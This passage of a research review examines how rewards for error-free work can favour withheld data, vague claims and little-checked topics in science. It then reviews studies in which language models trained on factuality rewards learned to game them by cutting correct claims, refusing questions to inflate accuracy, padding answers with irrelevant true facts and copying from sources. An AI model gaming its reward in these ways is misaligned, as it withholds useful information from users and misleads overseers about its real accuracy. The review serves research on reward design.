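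These figures count errors of every size, including a *p* of .0002 printed as *p* < .0001. The error probability *e* covers only errors that matter to a paper's conclusion, and the evidence on those is thinner. In the 2012 papers, 14 of 178 without shared data (7.9%) and 7 of 108 with shared data (6.5%) had at least one error that changed a result's significance. The odds ratio is 0.8, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 2.1. The clean split in the 2004 papers didn't recur, but a twofold difference in either direction would fit these numbers. Nuijten and colleagues put little trust in their own tests for such errors, because the errors were so rare that the tests could have missed even a very large effect.

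### Requests, policies and voluntary posting

The findings may disagree partly because they concern different decisions. An author who receives a data request knows that a particular person intends to reanalyse the data, and the paper is already in print. If fear of exposure leads authors to hide errors, the effect should be strongest in this situation. When authors post data with a new paper, they may reasonably expect that nobody will open the file.

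If a journal requires data from everyone, sharing no longer separates willing authors from reluctant ones. At the decision-making journal that Nuijten and colleagues studied, the proportion of papers with data rose from 8.6% to 87.4% after the policy began, and in 2013 and 2014 it was 100%. Studies of such a policy can instead test whether errors become rarer, either because authors check their work more carefully or because careless authors go elsewhere.

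Results are mixed on whether requiring authors to share data reduces errors. At PLOS, which began requiring data in March 2014, the average share of inconsistent results in a paper rose from 12.5% to 13.5%. At *Frontiers*, which asked for data less firmly, it rose from 13.1% to 16.2% over the same period. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.92). But the error rate at the decision-making journal rose after its policy began, while the rate at its comparison journal fell. Neither comparison showed an effect on errors that change whether a result is statistically significant.

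An AI research agent that chooses which files to release is most like an author who posts data voluntarily, and the evidence linking errors to withheld data is weakest for such authors. The comparison is loose, though, because none of these authors was rewarded for each year in which nobody corrected them.

### Fear or carelessness?

Even if a large new study confirmed that researchers who refuse data requests make more errors, it wouldn't follow that they refuse because of the errors. Wicherts and colleagues point out that people who manage their data badly may make more reporting mistakes and also be unable to find the files later. They cite a survey of 192 Dutch psychologists in which only a third said they archived their data, and many of those meant a copy on their own computer, on a CD or on a shelf.

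Anyone who reads the paper can see a *p*-value that contradicts its test statistic, so withholding the data doesn't hide it. Most authors presumably didn't know about the error. These inconsistencies are at most an unreliable sign of errors that can be found only with the data, since a paper can have consistent *p*-values throughout and still rest on a badly miscoded variable.

Errors can lean towards significance, as 47 of the 49 did in the first study, even when researchers are honest. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) reports that participants were almost 20% more likely to spot a simple coding error when it produced a result they didn't expect. Errors that produce expected results are therefore more likely to be published.

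Some researchers say they fear that sharing data will expose their errors. One respondent in *What Drives Academic Data Sharing?* was afraid that somebody else would find "a mistake somewhere that I didn't find myself". In the same survey, though, the most common worry about how others would use the data was that they would publish from it first.

How many people admit to the fear depends on the question. In *Systematic reviewers' perspectives on sharing review data, analytic code, and other materials*, 29% worried that sharing would lead others to find errors in their data or code, and 50% worried that others would publish results from their data. *Open science practices among authors published in complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine* asked instead about obstacles to sharing data from an actual study. Only nine people, or 3.7%, mentioned errors, while 22% didn't know how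 to prepare the data and 19% lacked the time. People can worry about errors and still share their data, and those who hid data to avoid correction may not want to say so in a survey.

Another survey, reported in *Data Sharing in Psychology* (Houtkoop, Chambers and colleagues, 2018), received 600 responses from authors in psychology. The barriers they perceived included custom, extra work, a lack of skills and a preference for sharing on request. According to the University of Marburg's *Worries connected to Open Science*, the survey also covered fears, including the fear that someone would find errors or reach different conclusions. Houtkoop and colleagues wrote to 14,184 addresses, so only about 4% of the people they contacted may have answered, and those who did could well be more interested in open data than the rest.

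Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) reports racial and institutional biases in access to both articles and scientific data. A refusal caused by such bias is not evidence of whether the paper is right.

Under a survival reward, an author's motive for not sharing data makes little difference. Losing a file through carelessness and hiding it out of nervousness both make the paper harder to correct, and the author benefits either way.

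### What editors find when they ask

Journal editors can more easily study whether withheld data conceal errors, because they can demand the data before accepting a paper. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020 in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). He had spreadsheets of individual patients' measurements for 153 of them. He looked for signs of false data such as duplicated rows, impossible values, wrong calculations and material copied from other papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if its problems were bad enough that it would have deserved retraction had it been published.

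When Carlisle had the spreadsheets, he found false data in 67 of 153 trials (44%) and judged 40 of them zombies. Without spreadsheets, he found false data in 6 of 373 trials (2%) and judged 3 of them zombies. Some of this difference must come from how trials were chosen for data requests. At first Carlisle asked for data only when a trial looked suspicious, and later the journal asked authors in the seven countries that submitted the most trials.

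Comparing all the trials from before and after the policy change avoids some of this problem. The proportion of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65% after March 2019, and the proportion in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. After allowing for the spreadsheets, the date of submission made no clear difference. If false data and zombies were as common in the earlier trials as in the later ones, Carlisle caught only about 13% of the earlier trials with false data, and about 15% of the zombies. This is a rough estimate of how low *d* can be when an already suspicious expert reads a manuscript without the data.

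The spreadsheets didn't bring *d* to 1 either. In one trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers in a column only at the fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial before asking for its data, and Carlisle found the copied blocks in that spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. That analysis took more than 24 hours. Carlisle alone also decided what counted as false, and raises the possibility that earlier experience with certain countries led to harsher judgements of their trials.

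*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the later period. The journal had patient data for all 35 trials that deserved retraction, and without the data, those trials looked much like the rest. They came from single hospitals and had slightly fewer authors, but a standard risk-of-bias checklist rated them no worse than trials with milder problems. The paper doesn't independently confirm Carlisle's figures, because it draws on largely the same trials and original investigations.

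The *Anaesthesia* trials also don't fit the idea that people with bad data refuse to share them. Carlisle found false data in spreadsheets that 67 sets of authors had supplied. Among the 209 trials, authors offered their data openly or on request for 10 of the 35 worst manuscripts (29%), compared with 24 of the other 174 (14%). When publication depends on sharing, researchers with seriously flawed work may share their data, perhaps because they don't expect anyone to check the spreadsheets.

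At another journal, *Molecular Brain*, editor-in-chief Tsuyoshi Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and 2019 and asked for the raw data behind 41 of them because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) reports that authors withdrew 21 of the 41, and that 19 of the remaining 20 came back with incomplete or otherwise inadequate data. In seven cases, the data didn't match the results in the manuscript.

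Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. We can't tell from the numbers how often this happened, because the same email also asked for exact *p*-values and corrections for multiple tests, and some authors may have preferred a less demanding journal. Miyakawa made no such request for the other 139 manuscripts, so nobody knows how many of those would also have been withdrawn.

Miyakawa had insisted on seeing the evidence behind the 40 manuscripts he lost or rejected, but researchers got around this demand for 14 of them by publishing in other journals. Twelve of the 14 appeared in journals that require or recommend sharing data with readers who ask. When Miyakawa asked for the data behind those 12, ten sets of authors didn't reply, one declined, and one sent data for a single sample per condition where there should have been six.

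*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data from every trial it sent out for review. Of 68 sets of authors, 59 (87%) supplied the data. Psychologists had supplied theirs in 27% and 38% of cases when a stranger asked after publication. The fields and years differ, but the contrast suggests that many authors who refuse to share data could do so if they had a reason to.

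For six of the 68 trials (9%), the researchers wrote back to say that they had found errors in their own manuscript, although nobody had pointed to a problem. There was no comparison group, and some of them might have noticed anyway, but most likely they looked again once they knew that an editor would. If so, a request for data can lower *e* as well as raise *d*.

Shared data reveal errors only if someone checks them. The review *The academic impact of Open Science* describes an attempt to reproduce the results of 35 psychology articles from their open data. The team fully reproduced 11 without help and 11 more after contacting the authors, but the other 13 each had at least one number that they couldn't reproduce. The work took considerable time, and according to the same review, researchers rarely reuse shared data for this purpose. But at the decision-making journal with the data policy,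 someone found anomalies in one article's open data, and the journal retracted the article. Under a survival reward, that article would probably have scored better at a similar journal without the policy.

In medicine, most authors still offer their data only on request. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that 72 of 100 randomised trials offered data on request and 9 offered them openly. Ninety-five of the 100 shared no code.

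This evidence supports the claim about *d* much more firmly than the claim about *e*. Withholding data lowers *d* whatever the author's reason, because some errors can't be found without the data. Whether authors who withhold data also make more errors is in dispute, but a survival reward would go wrong either way. If the error rates are equal, papers without data get fewer flags, and if those papers are worse, they can still come out ahead, as system B did. The dispute matters when a developer has to decide whether to treat missing data as a sign that a paper is more likely to be wrong.

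## Do vague claims and little-read topics escape correction?

A paper that shares all its data can still be hard to correct if its claim is too vague for any data to contradict, or if nobody competent reads the paper.

### One claim, weakened four times

The philosopher Karl Popper held that an empirical claim has more content the more it rules out. He counted "It will rain here tomorrow" as empirical, but not "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", because no weather could contradict the second. Most vague claims fall between the two. The table starts with an invented claim about vitamin D and weakens it four times.

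| Claim | What the author dropped | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "In Americans over 60 with depression, 2,000 units of vitamin D a day for six months lowers scores on a 27-point questionnaire by 2 to 4 points more than a placebo does." | Nothing | A sound trial in this group where the effect is clearly below 2 points or clearly above 4 |
| "In this group, that dose lowers depression scores." | The size of the effect | A trial of that dose where scores don't fall. A drop of 0.1 points or of 10 would fit the claim. |
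| "Vitamin D lowers depression scores." | The patients, dose and duration | Many failed trials with different doses and patients, because a defender can blame the details of any single one |
| "Vitamin D is linked to depression." | The direction, and the idea that vitamin D causes anything | Proof that the two are unrelated in every group and every analysis the phrase might cover |
| "Vitamin D may play a role in depression." | Any commitment that a link exists | Nothing that a study could report |

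An author who leaves the patients and the dose out of a claim about vitamin D seldom means that it works for everyone at any dose. That would be a bolder claim, since one failed trial would refute it. But a reader can't tell from the sentence what the author does mean.

Popper also pointed out that claims with more content are less likely to be true. Suppose the real effect is equally likely to be anywhere from a 5-point fall to a 5-point rise. The exact claim then has a 20% chance of being true, and the claim that the dose lowers scores has a 50% chance. A perfect trial would contradict the exact claim four times out of five, but it could never contradict "may play a role".

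Withholding data lowers only *d*, but vague wording lowers *e* as well, because a paper that claims less has fewer ways to be wrong. Even a reward for correctness, 1 − *e*, would therefore favour vague papers unless it also rewarded specific claims.

Better studies don't do much to test a claim that predicts only the direction of a difference. *Our statistics don’t suck, our theories do* (2018) quotes an argument that the psychologist Paul Meehl made in 1967. Physical theories usually predict a number, so more precise measurement makes a wrong theory more likely to fail. Psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a large enough study will find some difference, and a theory with no merit has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

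### Caveats that leave a test and caveats that don't

Some qualifications make a claim more accurate without making it harder to test. "The trial enrolled only women, so the result may not hold for men" limits the claim to women, but that claim is as testable as before. Saying that an effect could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points still rules out an effect of 8. By contrast, "effects may depend on individual and contextual factors" can be used to explain away any failed trial, because it doesn't name the factors.

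One way to tell them apart is to ask what result would make the author withdraw the claim. An author who adds the caveat about women can still answer that question. A claim that uses "may" can also pass this test if the doubt is real. An author who has studied twelve patients is right to write that a drug may work, and can add which larger trial would settle it.

A survival reward does not distinguish between these caveats, since each lowers the chance of a flag. Penalising every "may" would be no better, because it would push authors to overstate weak results.

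### Obscure wording and untestable hypotheses

If vague or obscure wording protects bad work, it should be more common in bad papers. Markowitz and Hancock (2016), in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, compared 253 papers retracted for faked or manipulated data with 253 unretracted papers from the same journals, matched by year and topic where possible. Most of the papers were biomedical. The study's index of obscure writing rises with jargon, abstract language and causal words such as "depend", and falls with readability and positive words such as "support".

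The fraudulent papers averaged 1.17 on this index and the matched papers −0.46. Another 62 papers, which journals had retracted over problems such as ethics or authorship, averaged −0.86, so retraction alone doesn't explain the difference. Fraudulent papers also averaged about 3.5 more references, which Markowitz and Hancock interpret as another way to make a paper laborious to check.

The difference is real but small, at about 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fraudulent paper would score higher than an unretracted one about 62% of the time. A classifier using the five features classified 57.2% of the papers correctly and wrongly flagged 46% of the unretracted ones as fraudulent. If one paper in a hundred were fraudulent, only about 1.3% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent.

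The index also measures how hard a text is to read, not how hard its claims are to test. A gene's name counts as jargon because it isn't an everyday word, yet it makes a claim more specific. "Vitamin D may play a role in depression" is easy to read but hard to test. Some of the gap could also come from authors writing in a second language, since first authors based in Asia wrote 31% of the fraudulent papers and 17% of the others. Markowitz and Hancock found that the gap didn't vary significantly between continents, but this doesn't show how large it would be if the fraudulent papers and the others came from the same mix of countries.

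More importantly, the study covers only detected fraud, so obscure writing didn't keep any of these 253 papers from being caught. If it helps other fraud escape detection, the fraud still in print is more obscure than this sample, and the study understates the difference. If obscure writing instead makes readers suspicious, the study overstates the difference. It would help to know whether journals took longer to retract the more obscure papers, but Markowitz and Hancock don't report that.

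Psychologists have written more directly about whether claims can be tested. Scheel (2022), in *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong*, notes that people who tried to assess psychology's replication crisis struggled to find unambiguous definitions of the field's claims. If a claim has no agreed meaning, its author can answer a failed replication by saying that the replicators tested something else. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, write that reforms that formalised hypothesis testing unexpectedly led psychologists to begin to realise that they may not be ready to test hypotheses at all.

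Haeffel (2022) writes in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that published psychology studies support nearly all of their hypotheses, and attributes this to a bias towards positive findings. Loose hypotheses could also contribute to the high rate of support, because more results count as a success.

### Little-studied genes

Even a precise claim can go uncorrected if nobody checks it. Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019) suggested in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes* that this might be exploited by paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or authorship to researchers who need publications. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and scientists have studied most of them very little. An editor can find many expert reviewers for a paper on a famous gene, but hardly any for an obscure one. A mill could write separate papers claiming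 that the same obscure gene matters in breast cancer, liver cancer and so on, and place each in a different minor journal under different authors' names.

The suspicion began with a gene called TPD52L2. Scientists had published about one paper a year on it since 1998, then five very similar ones appeared in less than a year, each about a different cancer. Byrne had identified the gene years earlier and was one of the few people likely to notice. Five extra papers on a famous gene would hardly have stood out, so the gene's obscurity helped expose the series, even if it had protected each paper from expert review.

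Searches turned up 48 papers of this kind, many with an error that anyone could check. To switch off a gene, a laboratory uses a short strand of genetic material that matches it, then publishes the strand's sequence next to the name of its target. Nobody can recognise a sequence by eye, but a search tool called Blastn shows what it matches. According to *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, 38 of the 48 papers misidentified at least one sequence. Journals retracted 14 of the 48 after Byrne and a colleague wrote to the editors.

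Park, West and colleagues (2022) later ran a much larger search, reported in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*. They screened more than 11,700 papers with a program, checked by hand the 3,423 it flagged, and confirmed wrong sequences in 712. Other researchers had cited these papers 17,183 times, yet 97% of the 712 had no correction, retraction or expression of concern. Some of the errors may be copying slips that leave the experiment sound, and those would not count towards *e*.

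The faulty papers tended to study well-known genes, although Byrne's team had expected obscure ones. Their main genes had a median of 167 papers each in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen gene. Park and colleagues, who include Byrne, suggest that bad manuscripts are easier to publish when they cover genes with a known function, because those genes interest editors and readers more.

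But a random gene is a poor baseline. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers concentrate on a small share of genes. Sound papers therefore also tend to be about well-known genes. Testing whether bad papers favour obscure genes would require comparing them with sound papers from the same journals.

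### Citations without checking

Papers in prominent journals don't seem to get corrected much more often. Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, checked four years of *Molecular Cancer*, a journal that became one of the most cited in its field during that time. Of 334 papers with human sequences to check, 91 (27%) had at least one wrong sequence. Other researchers had cited those 91 papers 7,932 times. Journal notices had corrected wrong sequences in only two of the 91, and one of those notices still contained a wrong sequence. Both this count and the larger search left out papers that journals had already fully corrected, so the true correction rates are higher by an unknown amount.

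People can cite a paper without checking it. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cite these papers.

Park and colleagues' results suggest how much difference a few people who check papers can make. They found 75 faulty papers on 17 genes, most of which had featured in the earlier suspicious papers. Journals had issued some kind of notice on 13 of the 75 (17%), compared with 2 of 436 faulty papers in *Oncology Reports* (0.5%). Byrne's team had already reported 31 of the 75 in earlier studies, which probably explains much of the difference.

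### Public data and too few readers

Papers based on open data may also go unread. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to recruit about 10,000 Americans every two years, and anyone can download the results. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues found 341 papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools have helped authors, and perhaps paper mills, produce these papers in bulk.

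Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression. If researchers test enough factors, some will look significant by chance, and none of the 28 papers corrected for this. When Suchak and colleagues applied a correction to all 28 together, 13 links remained significant. The other 15 aren't necessarily false, because the correction is cautious. But it accounted only for the 28 published links, not for any that researchers had tested and dropped.

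Repeating one of these analyses would probably give the published number. The problem is the choice of what to analyse and report, which a reader can see only by comparing many papers or by knowing what else the authors could have done. Because the data were public, Suchak and colleagues could compare the survey years used in 14 papers on one index of inflammation with the years available. They found that ten of the papers used only some of those years.

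Byrne and Stender (2025) point out in *More science friction for less science fiction* that all 341 papers had passed editors and peer reviewers. We can only infer that most got little scrutiny, because nobody measured how closely readers examined each one, but duplicate papers support the inference. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that linked the same factor to the same condition as at least one other. Six papers in a single year linked the same score to chronic kidney disease. On 67 occasions, the duplicates had appeared in the same journal. An editor who missed or didn't mind an earlier version in their own journal probably hadn't examined the analysis closely.

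Some of these papers do get cited. Maupin and colleagues found three that linked low vitamin D in the blood to depression. In a more thorough analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and reliable access to food. The three simpler papers together were cited 30 times, and the thorough one twice. The wording of the three papers may also protect them, since their authors could reply that they had claimed only an association.

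Maupin and colleagues also used language models to rewrite three published papers with altered numbers. Each took about two hours, and all three scored below the level that usually raises concern on a leading plagiarism checker. If papers are this quick to produce, their number can grow much faster than the number of people able to check them. Each paper then gets less attention, even on a popular topic.

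Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* that publishers have started to discourage submissions that use open health datasets. This may reduce the number of such submissions, but it also exposes careful teams that use public data to a suspicion that teams with private data avoid.

### Errors that leave no record

Counting corrections can't show whether obscure topics or vague claims protect errors, because errors that escape leave no record. Suppose journals correct 1% of papers on popular topics and 0.2% of papers on obscure ones. If a tenth of the papers in each group are wrong, readers have caught 10% of the errors on popular topics and only 2% on obscure ones. But if readers catch 10% of errors in both groups, then 10% of the popular papers are wrong and only 2% of the obscure ones. Both cases produce the same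 correction rates, because each rate is the product *ed* of the share of papers that are wrong and the share of those errors that readers catch.

Separating *e* from *d* requires looking for errors whether or not anyone has complained. Screening genetic sequences can find one kind of error this way. A researcher could screen papers on rarely studied and heavily studied genes, then calculate the share of errors in each group that journals had already corrected. Park and colleagues had much of the necessary data but didn't report corrections separately for rarely and heavily studied genes.

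Doing the same for vague claims would be harder, because the screening program compares a printed sequence with a known answer, and a claim that rules nothing out has no such answer. Researchers could instead have readers rate a large set of claims for testability, then follow the papers for years to see which ones journals correct.

For this reason, vague wording has the weakest direct evidence of the three ways to lower *d*. On withheld data, Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, found far more false data when he had the spreadsheets than when he didn't. On obscure topics, hundreds of documented errors have known histories, although they don't show that errors on obscure topics last longer. On wording, the evidence is a small difference in style between sound papers and detected frauds. The case that vagueness protects a paper rests mainly on logic, since nobody can show a claim is wrong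 if no result could contradict it.

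## What do language models learn when every wrong statement costs them?

Developers can train a language model under a different reward and count its claims before and after, which nobody can do with a scientific field. They have often done this with rewards for factual accuracy. In a typical design, one program splits an answer into separate claims and another looks for evidence on each. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year. Under the strictest rule, the reward is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise.

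Penalising a model for each wrong statement is a small, fast version of a survival reward, because an answer earns credit for having no recorded errors. The checker examines every claim, so no error goes unread, but a model can still raise its correctness score by stating fewer claims (claim minimisation). If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 15 claims is free of errors 21% of the time, and an answer with five claims 59% of the time.

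A model can improve by saying less. If it drops only false claims, it becomes more accurate and still gives the reader the same number of correct claims. If the number of correct claims also falls, the model is protecting its score by leaving out correct information.

### Correct claims lost with the wrong ones

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with the all-or-nothing rule. They tested the models on FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, and on FactScore and LongFact, which ask for long factual answers from memory. For each test they reported the number of claims per answer and the share that were correct, which multiply to give the number of correct claims per answer.

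| Test and model | Claims per answer | Correct claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FactScore, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| FactScore, Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
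| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

The number of correct claims fell in every row, but the number lost for each bad claim removed varied. On FactScore, Qwen3-4B lost about two correct claims and about nine bad ones per answer, which many readers would accept. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B lost about six correct claims and fewer than two bad ones. Some of the lost correct claims may have been padding, since the counts don't measure whether a claim was useful.

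The table covers training in which the checker received only the final answer. In a second version, the checker also received a summary of the model's reasoning. Correct claims also fell in five of the six comparisons in that version. The exception was Qwen3-4B on FactScore, where correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 while the total number of claims halved, so the reward doesn't always reduce the number of correct claims.

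Wang and colleagues had tried to prevent thin answers from the start. A language model rated how detailed each answer was, and the reward fell by 0.2 if the answer gave no extra detail, by 0.1 if it gave some and not at all if it was rich. But even one false claim lowered the reward by a full point. Giving a rich answer instead of a bare one therefore raised the expected reward only if it reduced the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points. Suppose a model's bare answer is certain to be true and each further claim has a 95% chance of being true. A rich answer with four further claims has an 81% chance of being error-free, so its expected reward is slightly higher than the bare answer's. With five further claims, the chance drops to 77%, and the bare answer has the higher expected reward.

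Wang and colleagues then tried two other remedies. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the one it would have given before training. This barely changed the number of claims. They suspect that the old answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept choosing the short, accurate ones, even though it was instructed to ignore accuracy. The other rewarded the model for the number of claims it made relative to the old answer, counting false claims as much as true ones. The answers got longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three designs on all three tests.

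### When declining to answer pays

A model can avoid making false claims by refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues counted a refusal as correct when they scored whole answers for accuracy, and the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FactScore questions. Refusals explain only part of the drop in the table. If 30% of the answers contained no claims, the rest averaged about 7.4 claims, less than half of the original 16.6.

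The models also learned to decline questions before they learned to answer more of them correctly. On short trivia questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. MiMo-7B's wrong answers still fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its correct answers didn't rise noticeably until later. By the end, it answered 43% of the questions correctly, up from 37%, and left about 30% unanswered, up from 2%.

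A larger reward for refusing can have extreme results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* One, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever *p* is below two thirds.

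Amatya and colleagues gave 500 hard factual questions to the released KnowRL model. It refused 93% of them, compared with 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. But its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score leaves out refused questions. Anyone who saw only that score would think training had improved the model's factual knowledge. Someone who wanted to avoid misinformation might still prefer the trained model, since its wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33.

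The reward didn't always produce this behaviour. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own models with KnowRL, four runs ended up refusing at least 97% of the training questions, while a fifth refused about 0.2%. Only the fifth run combined a preparatory round of training on examples with the lower learning rate given in the original paper. The reward favoured refusal, but whether a model learned to refuse also depended on its starting point and training settings.

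### True claims that don't answer the question

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are correct can have a different effect from rewarding it for spotless answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025. The table averages the results over six tests. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

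| Reward | Share correct | Correct claims | Other claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share correct | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share correct, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share correct, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports in its table that, with a reward for accuracy alone, the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40 and the number of correct claims rose. These results don't support the warning in the paper's introduction that such a reward makes answers much shorter.

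The formula may explain why. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them are correct, it earns

*F*/(*T* + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. One correct claim earns 0.5, while nine correct claims earn 0.9. Amatya and colleagues point out that the formula therefore rewards longer answers when the share of correct claims stays the same. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is higher than the answer's current score. An answer with 30 correct claims out of 40 scores 0.73, so a claim that is 80% likely to be right is worth adding. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that claim would lower the expected score for accuracy. The two projects also used different models and training questions, so the formula probably isn't the whole explanation.

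But the win rate fell to 43.5% because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Rewarding detail made this worse. When the reward grew with the number of correct claims, the model added general statements that were true but less relevant. Like the weakened claims about vitamin D, these statements are unlikely to be wrong and tell the reader little. The number of correct claims per answer rose to 38.3, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead gave extra reward to answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, the win rate rose to 54.4%, with 29.0 correct claims per answer. Giving detail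 more weight brought the win rate back below 50%, even with this extra reward.

Amatya and colleagues reproduced this method with 11% of the original training steps and a lighter form of fine-tuning. The share of correct claims rose by only one to three percentage points and the number of correct claims fell slightly, but the training was too short to refute the original result. They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, and the average reward rose with the number of such claims. But these claims were about as common in answers from models trained by other methods, so this reward may not have caused them.

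A model can also lower its risk of being marked wrong by copying from its source document. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that checkers which compare each statement with the source favour text taken from it. The paper treats this copying as a way of gaming the reward, because readers find heavily copied answers less useful.

### Keeping the correct claims

An all-or-nothing reward can teach a model to drop false claims while keeping almost all the correct ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. On biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

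Training also included a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, which Wang and colleagues had left out. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of its general abilities. The model therefore kept its correct claims because other parts of the training limited how much it could change, not because of the reward alone.

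This reward is closer to a survival reward than Wang and colleagues' version, which failed any factual claim that the reference material didn't support. Chen, Asai and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize claims that no document addresses, so a model could exploit it by making such claims. That doesn't seem to have happened with the biographies. The final test counted unsupported claims as wrong, and those fell from about 21 to 5 per answer. The choice of training questions may have helped, since Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded any question for which they found fewer than three documents. A research agent that chooses its own topics wouldn't have that restriction.

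### An agent that didn't find the trick

In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) looked for claim minimisation in something closer to a research agent. Their agent designs small machine learning systems and explains its choices. If it claims that a patient's age matters for a prediction, for example, a checker can remove age from the data, retrain the system and measure any drop in accuracy. The explanation's score is the average drop over all its claims.

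Because the score is an average, claims that make no difference lower it. Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, and four of them each produce a drop of 0.05 while the other six produce none. The explanation scores 0.02. If the agent deletes those six, the score rises to 0.05, although the system it designed is the same.

The agent searched for designs that maximised accuracy plus a weight *λ* times the explanation score. Lee and colleagues point out that if this second term is tiny, the absence of gaming proves nothing, because the agent had no reason to try. They therefore measure a pressure ratio:

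*ρ* = average of (*λ* × explanation score) / standard deviation of accuracy

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between the designs the agent tries. If it is two percentage points and the explanation term adds 0.1 points on average, *ρ* is 0.05, and the explanations hardly affect which design wins. In the agent's original configuration, *ρ* was between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six datasets.

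Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until *ρ* was between 5 and 64. The number of claims didn't fall significantly on any dataset. On the Madelon dataset, for instance, the agent made 20.3 claims per design when explanations carried no weight and 21.0 at the highest weight. When the researchers explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims, the number did fall, by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. Two runs of the same configuration differed by up to 11%, so the smallest of these reductions isn't far above the noise.

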